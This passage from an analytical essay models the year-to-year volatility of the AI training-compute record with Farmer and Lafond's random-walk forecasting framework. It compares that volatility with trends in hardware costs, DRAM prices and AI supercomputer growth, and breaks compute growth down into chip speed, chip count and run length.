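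The training-compute record shows no carry-over. The correlation between consecutive changes is about zero if the series includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and about −0.5 if it excludes them. Given a standard error of nearly 0.3, a correlation of zero is compatible with the weak correlations for transistors and DRAM, but −0.5 is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.45.

Farmer and Lafond also checked for heavy tails, meaning that extreme shocks are more common than under a bell curve. In their simulations, heavy tails mostly enlarged the errors of short-range forecasts, whereas the real errors were too large at every range, so they concluded that there was little evidence for heavy tails. But even with θ = 0.63, the real errors were somewhat larger than predicted one and two years ahead, where heavy tails would have the most effect.

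### Are faster technologies noisier?

The table gives drift (the average yearly change) and K for the fastest technologies in the sample, with solar panels as a slower example. It shows Farmer and Lafond's values both in natural logs and in OOM. The drifts are negative because costs fall. The last column divides K by the size of the drift.

| Series | Years of data | Drift (natural log) | K (natural log) | Drift (OOM) | K (OOM) | K relative to drift |
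|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| DRAM | 37 | −0.45 | 0.38 | −0.20 | 0.17 | 0.8 |
| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | −0.36 | 0.29 | −0.16 | 0.13 | 0.8 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 0.83 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Solar panels | 34 | −0.10 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| Training-compute record | 14 | +1.60 | 1.61 to 1.73 | +0.69 | 0.70 to 0.75 | 1.0 to 1.1 |

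The values in the last column determine how often progress stops for a year. If yearly changes follow a bell curve, transistor costs fail to fall in about one year in 50 and DRAM costs in about one in eight, while the compute record fails to rise in more than one in six.

Farmer and Lafond found that faster technologies are generally noisier, and fitted the relationship in two ways. One is a straight line, with both quantities in natural logs:

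K = 0.02 + 0.76 × rate

Growth of 5× a year is a rate of 1.61, so the line predicts K = 0.02 + 0.76 × 1.61 = 1.24, or 0.54 OOM. The other is a straight line through the logarithms of both quantities:

K = e^(−0.68) × rate^0.72

That gives 0.71, or 0.31 OOM. The first fit has an R² of 0.87 and the second 0.73.

Both predictions are long extrapolations, because a rate of 1.61 is nearly twice that of DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the sample. Only five of the 53 technologies improved by more than 0.12 a year, so the fits depend on very few points at the fast end. The log-log fit also predicts a K of only 0.45 for DNA sequencing, when the actual value is 0.83, so its lower prediction for AI is probably the less reliable one.

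The sample selection may account for some of the relationship, because technologies with slow progress and noisy prices fail the test for statistically significant improvement and are excluded. US corn, for example, was excluded with a drift of −0.02 and a K of 0.17.

The measured volatility of the compute record is above both predictions, but the estimate isn't very precise. With 13 yearly changes, the 90% interval is about 0.57 to 1.14 for a K of 0.75, and 0.53 to 1.06 for a K of 0.70. The linear prediction of 0.54 is at the edge of these intervals, and the log-log prediction of 0.31 is well below them. K falls to 0.64 if we use only Epoch AI's dated list, which has larger early models than OpenAI's list. For the five years since 2020, K is 0.55, almost exactly the linear prediction, but with only five changes the match could be luck.

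Errors in the compute estimates also add to K. If each estimate in the record is accurate to within a factor of three, removing the errors would lower a K of 0.70 to just under 0.6. So the record could well be about as noisy as we would expect for a technology improving at 5× a year, if the linear relationship holds at such a fast rate.

### How forecast errors grow

For a random walk with independent shocks, the expected squared error of a forecast is

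K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) uses the same formula as a baseline for forecasts based on cumulative production. The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated growth rate, which compounds every year and shrinks with more data.

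With carry-over between years, Farmer and Lafond's formula becomes

K² × A / (1 + θ²), where A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

The compute record has 14 year-end values, which give 13 changes (m = 13). For a forecast two years ahead (τ = 2), τ + τ²/m is 2 + 4/13 = 2.31. With θ = 0.63, A is 4.65, so the typical error is √(4.65 / (1 + 0.63²)) = 1.82 times K. At five years, it is 3.43 times K.

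The table gives typical errors in OOM. The last column instead assumes that the record varies around a fixed line. Yearly changes with a standard deviation of 0.70 then imply a typical residual of 0.70 / √2 = 0.5 OOM, and uncertainty about the line adds a little more.

| Years ahead | K = 0.31 (log-log fit) | K = 0.54 (linear fit) | K = 0.75 (compute record) | K = 0.75, no carry-over | Fixed line |
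|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

Choosing a random walk over a fixed line barely changes next year's forecast, but it greatly widens the range of outcomes after five years. At 5× a year, the central five-year forecast is growth of about 3,100-fold. Under a random walk, two thirds of outcomes would lie between 270-fold and 36,000-fold with the log-log K, or between 44-fold and 220,000-fold with the linear K. With a fixed line, the range is about 720-fold to 14,000-fold.

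The same formula gives more useful answers for technologies that change more slowly. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the cost of solar panels to calculate a probability of only about 5% that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The upper ends of the ranges for AI aren't believable. Starting from Grok 4, growth of 220,000-fold would mean a training run of about 10³² FLOP in mid-2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will perform 2 × 10²² operations per second if growth continues. At 40% utilisation for 8.6 months, about the longest run worth doing, that machine would complete 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the 10³² FLOP run would need roughly 600 times as much. Developers could combine several sites or use less precise arithmetic, but that wouldn't close such a large gap.

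A realistic range would therefore extend much further below the trend than above it. The central forecast, which assumes growth of 5× a year, is already nine times what the projected machine could do. A symmetric random walk contains no information about chips or power stations, which is a serious weakness when a series grows much faster than the hardware it runs on.

### Slowdowns and steps

Hardware trends have changed speed several times. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the cost of a standard computation from data on more than 200 devices, starting with manual arithmetic. Before the Second World War the cost barely fell. The most likely date for the break is 1944, but the data can't clearly distinguish it from neighbouring years, much as with training compute around 2010. After 1945 the rate of decline varied more than threefold between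 periods:

| Period | Fall in cost (natural log, % per year) | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45 | 0.20 |
| 1955–1965 | 43 | 0.18 |
| 1965–1975 | 36 | 0.16 |
| 1975–1985 | 22 | 0.09 |
| 1985–1995 | 74 | 0.32 |
| From 1995 | 61 | 0.26 |

Extending the 1975–1985 rate for another ten years would have overestimated the cost of computing in 1995 by 2.3 OOM. Nordhaus couldn't establish what caused the earlier slowdown.

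Another slowdown came in the 2010s. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) finds that computing power per dollar grew about tenfold every four years over the long run, but that the cheapest hardware improved at a rate of only tenfold every 10 to 16 years between about 2011 and 2017. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) accounts for new types of chips and cloud computing, and finds a slowdown only from the mid-2010s.

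These changes are smaller than those in training compute in absolute terms, but similar in proportion. Across all of these sources, hardware has improved by 0.06 to 0.32 OOM a year since 1945, while the growth rate of training compute rose by nearly 0.5 OOM a year around 2010. That rise made training compute grow almost four times as fast, and the improvement in computing costs sped up by almost as large a factor after 1985.

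DRAM prices test whether a random walk can account for a slowdown. Bergal (2020) found that the price of DRAM fell tenfold about every five years from 1957 to 2020, but that at the rate since 2010, the same fall would take about 14 years. Extending the long-run trend from 2010 would have predicted a fall of 2.0 OOM in ten years, but prices fell by 0.7 OOM. Farmer and Lafond's formula, with DRAM's K and θ = 0.63, gives a typical ten-year error of 0.8 OOM. The actual error of about 1.25 OOM was only about 1.6 times that, though it would look like a clear break to anyone who assumed a fixed trend. Wide intervals are useful here because they cover unpredicted changes in trend.

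The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026 is much harder to fit. Tom's Hardware's *One year into the AI-induced RAM apocalypse* (2026) tracks the price of a 32-gigabyte memory kit that normally cost $119 in July 2025, and $90 on sale. A year later it cost $459, a rise of 0.59 OOM even from the higher price. If DRAM prices had kept declining at the slower rate seen since 2010, they would have fallen by 0.07 OOM over that year, so the gap is 0.66 OOM, or four times DRAM's annual volatility. If annual deviations followed a bell curve, a shock that large would happen about once in 30,000 years.

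The price of one kit is weak evidence about a whole market, but other figures also show a steep rise. TechSpot (2026) cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that memory prices rose more than 400% from the start of 2024, and an analysis by computer scientist Daniel Lemire that puts prices per unit back at 2007 levels. The chief executive of SK Hynix, a large memory manufacturer, expects 2027 to be the worst year yet. If so, the shock is carrying over into later years, as Farmer and Lafond's θ implies. However, its size suggests that hardware costs have heavier tails than their 53 series showed.

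Demand from AI data centres caused most of this shortage. Hardware costs and the growth of training compute are therefore linked, and a surge in AI spending can increase the amount of compute in use while making each unit of memory more expensive.

AI chips haven't had a shock like that, but their price-performance has improved in steps. According to Epoch AI, it rose only 6% a year until Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. By mid-2024, it had fallen about 0.2 OOM behind steady growth at the average rate of 49% a year, and it then caught up. A 0.2 OOM deviation in training compute would be too small to notice.

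Chips on sale at the same time also differ far less in performance per dollar than AI models from the same year do in training compute. In the third quarter of 2025, a Google TPU delivered 18 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H20, the widest gap among the chips that Epoch AI lists separately. This gap overstates the difference in technology, because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. Among AI models from 2018, the largest took almost nine million times as much compute to train as the smallest.

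### Large jumps in other technologies

Another way to compare deviations is to count large jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, that is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. It found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years in 38 trends, but only 14 were both larger than a century and clearly out of line with the earlier trend. The trends were chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so ordinary trends should have fewer.

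By this measure, training compute has had no discontinuity. The largest candidate is GNMT in 2016, which was 2.4 orders of magnitude above the previous record on OpenAI's figures. At the earlier growth rate, that increase would have taken more than four years. It took less than one, so GNMT was about three and a half years early. AlphaGo Zero, measured from GNMT, was less than half a year early because the record had been rising so fast.

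But a ten-year threshold is very hard to meet when the trend is fast. At 0.69 OOM a year, a model would have to exceed the record about eight-million-fold to be ten years early, while a 150-fold improvement would be enough for transistor costs. Anyone planning for the effects of a very large training run would care more about how many times it exceeded the record than about how many years early it was.

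The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. AI Impacts calculates that the SS Great Eastern, a 19th-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's deviation is very different when measured against the steep trend of 2012–2016 than against the flatter trend of later years.

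How often a trend has large discontinuities seems to depend a lot on the kind of quantity it measures. Thirteen of the 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships and the height of buildings, had a discontinuity of at least ten years. Only two of the six trends in product performance did, and neither had one of a century or more. These are small groups of hand-picked trends, but the difference makes sense. A rich enough buyer can order a ship twice as long, built with existing methods, but can't order transistors at a tenth of the price.

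Training compute is more like the size of a ship, because it describes the scale of a project, which a developer can make much larger or smaller with the same technology.

### How much of the growth is hardware?

The table gives Epoch AI's intervals for the three sources of growth in training compute since 2018 and each source's share of that growth on a log scale.

| Part | Growth per year (10th to 90th percentile) | OOM per year | Share of growth |
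|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× (1.36 to 1.48) | 0.15 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× (1.50 to 1.91) | 0.23 | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× (1.37 to 1.71) | 0.18 | 33% |

If chips had stopped getting faster in 2018 and nothing else had changed, training compute would still have grown about 2.6× a year. Starting the analysis in 2017 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6× a year. Limiting it to the five largest models raises the share of compute growth that comes from the number of chips to 48%, so the number of chips seems to matter even more for those models.

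Even the growth in chip speed partly reflects higher spending. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast as its P100 from 2016, but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed per chip in leading AI supercomputers rose 1.6× a year, while AI chips in general improved by only 1.28× to 1.38× a year, depending on the number format. They think this is because the leading systems mostly use leading chips.

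In the same study, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year and their hardware cost grew 1.9×, so performance per dollar improved about 1.3× a year. On a log scale, about 70% of the performance growth came from higher spending and the rest from better technology. Training compute grew faster than supercomputer performance because training runs also got longer. The performance of company-owned systems grew 2.7× a year and the length of runs grew 1.53×. Together these give 4.1× a year, close to the 4.2× that Epoch AI estimates directly for the largest models since 2018.

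Better chips probably account for even less of the volatility than of the growth. If the hardware part were as volatile as transistor or DRAM costs, with a K of 0.10 to 0.17, and independent of the rest, it would account for only 2% to 6% of the variance in the compute record's yearly changes. The rest would come from the number of chips, the length of runs and errors in the estimates. This calculation is rough because developers often buy more chips and better chips at the same time. But the hardware part would have to be several times as volatile as these costs to change the conclusion.

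Hardware series are also smoother because a figure for performance per dollar averages over purchases by many companies, whereas a single project can set the compute record. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled in the third quarter of 2026, a rise of 0.30 OOM. By comparison, sales of AI computing power across the industry grow by about 0.10 OOM a quarter.

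### Which parts can jump or stall?

Chip speed can stall between generations, but it can't jump far. Nvidia's V100 supplied more than 90% of installed performance in the supercomputer data between 2019 and 2021. The A100 had become the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 passed half of the total by July 2024. A developer that moves from A100s to H100s gains about 0.5 OOM in chip speed at once, then has to wait for the next generation. Because companies buy from the same few suppliers, a delayed chip would slow most of them at the same time, lowering the whole frontier without adding much scatter around it.

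The length of runs can't jump far either, given the limit of about nine months on how long a run is worth continuing.

The number of chips is the least stable part of the hardware trend, but supercomputer performance has also had something like the plateau in training compute after AlphaGo Zero. Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend and may have remained the largest until 2021. They can't tell whether this was a real plateau or a gap in their data. Most of those machines ran scientific research, so they had little to do with AI training runs at the time. The performance of the leading machine grew about 1.9× a year from Oak Ridge's Summit in 2019 to xAI's Colossus in March 2025, compared with 2.5× for the top ten as a group.

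Since then the largest machines have stayed fairly close to their trend. If performance grew 2.5× a year from Colossus, the leading machine would reach about 9 × 10²⁰ operations per second by November 2026. Epoch AI's dashboard estimate for Colossus 2 is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, or roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second, which is 0.2 OOM higher. Pilz and colleagues expect power to become the main constraint. On their trend, the leading machine in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses.

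The total supply of chips changes fairly smoothly, but a developer can assign any fraction of its chips to one training run. Training compute can therefore fall much further from one model to the next than it can rise. Three months on all of Colossus 2 would give a model about 1 OOM more training compute than Grok 4, and going much further would take more sites, more time or less precise arithmetic. No physical limit prevents the same company from training its next model with 3 OOM less compute.
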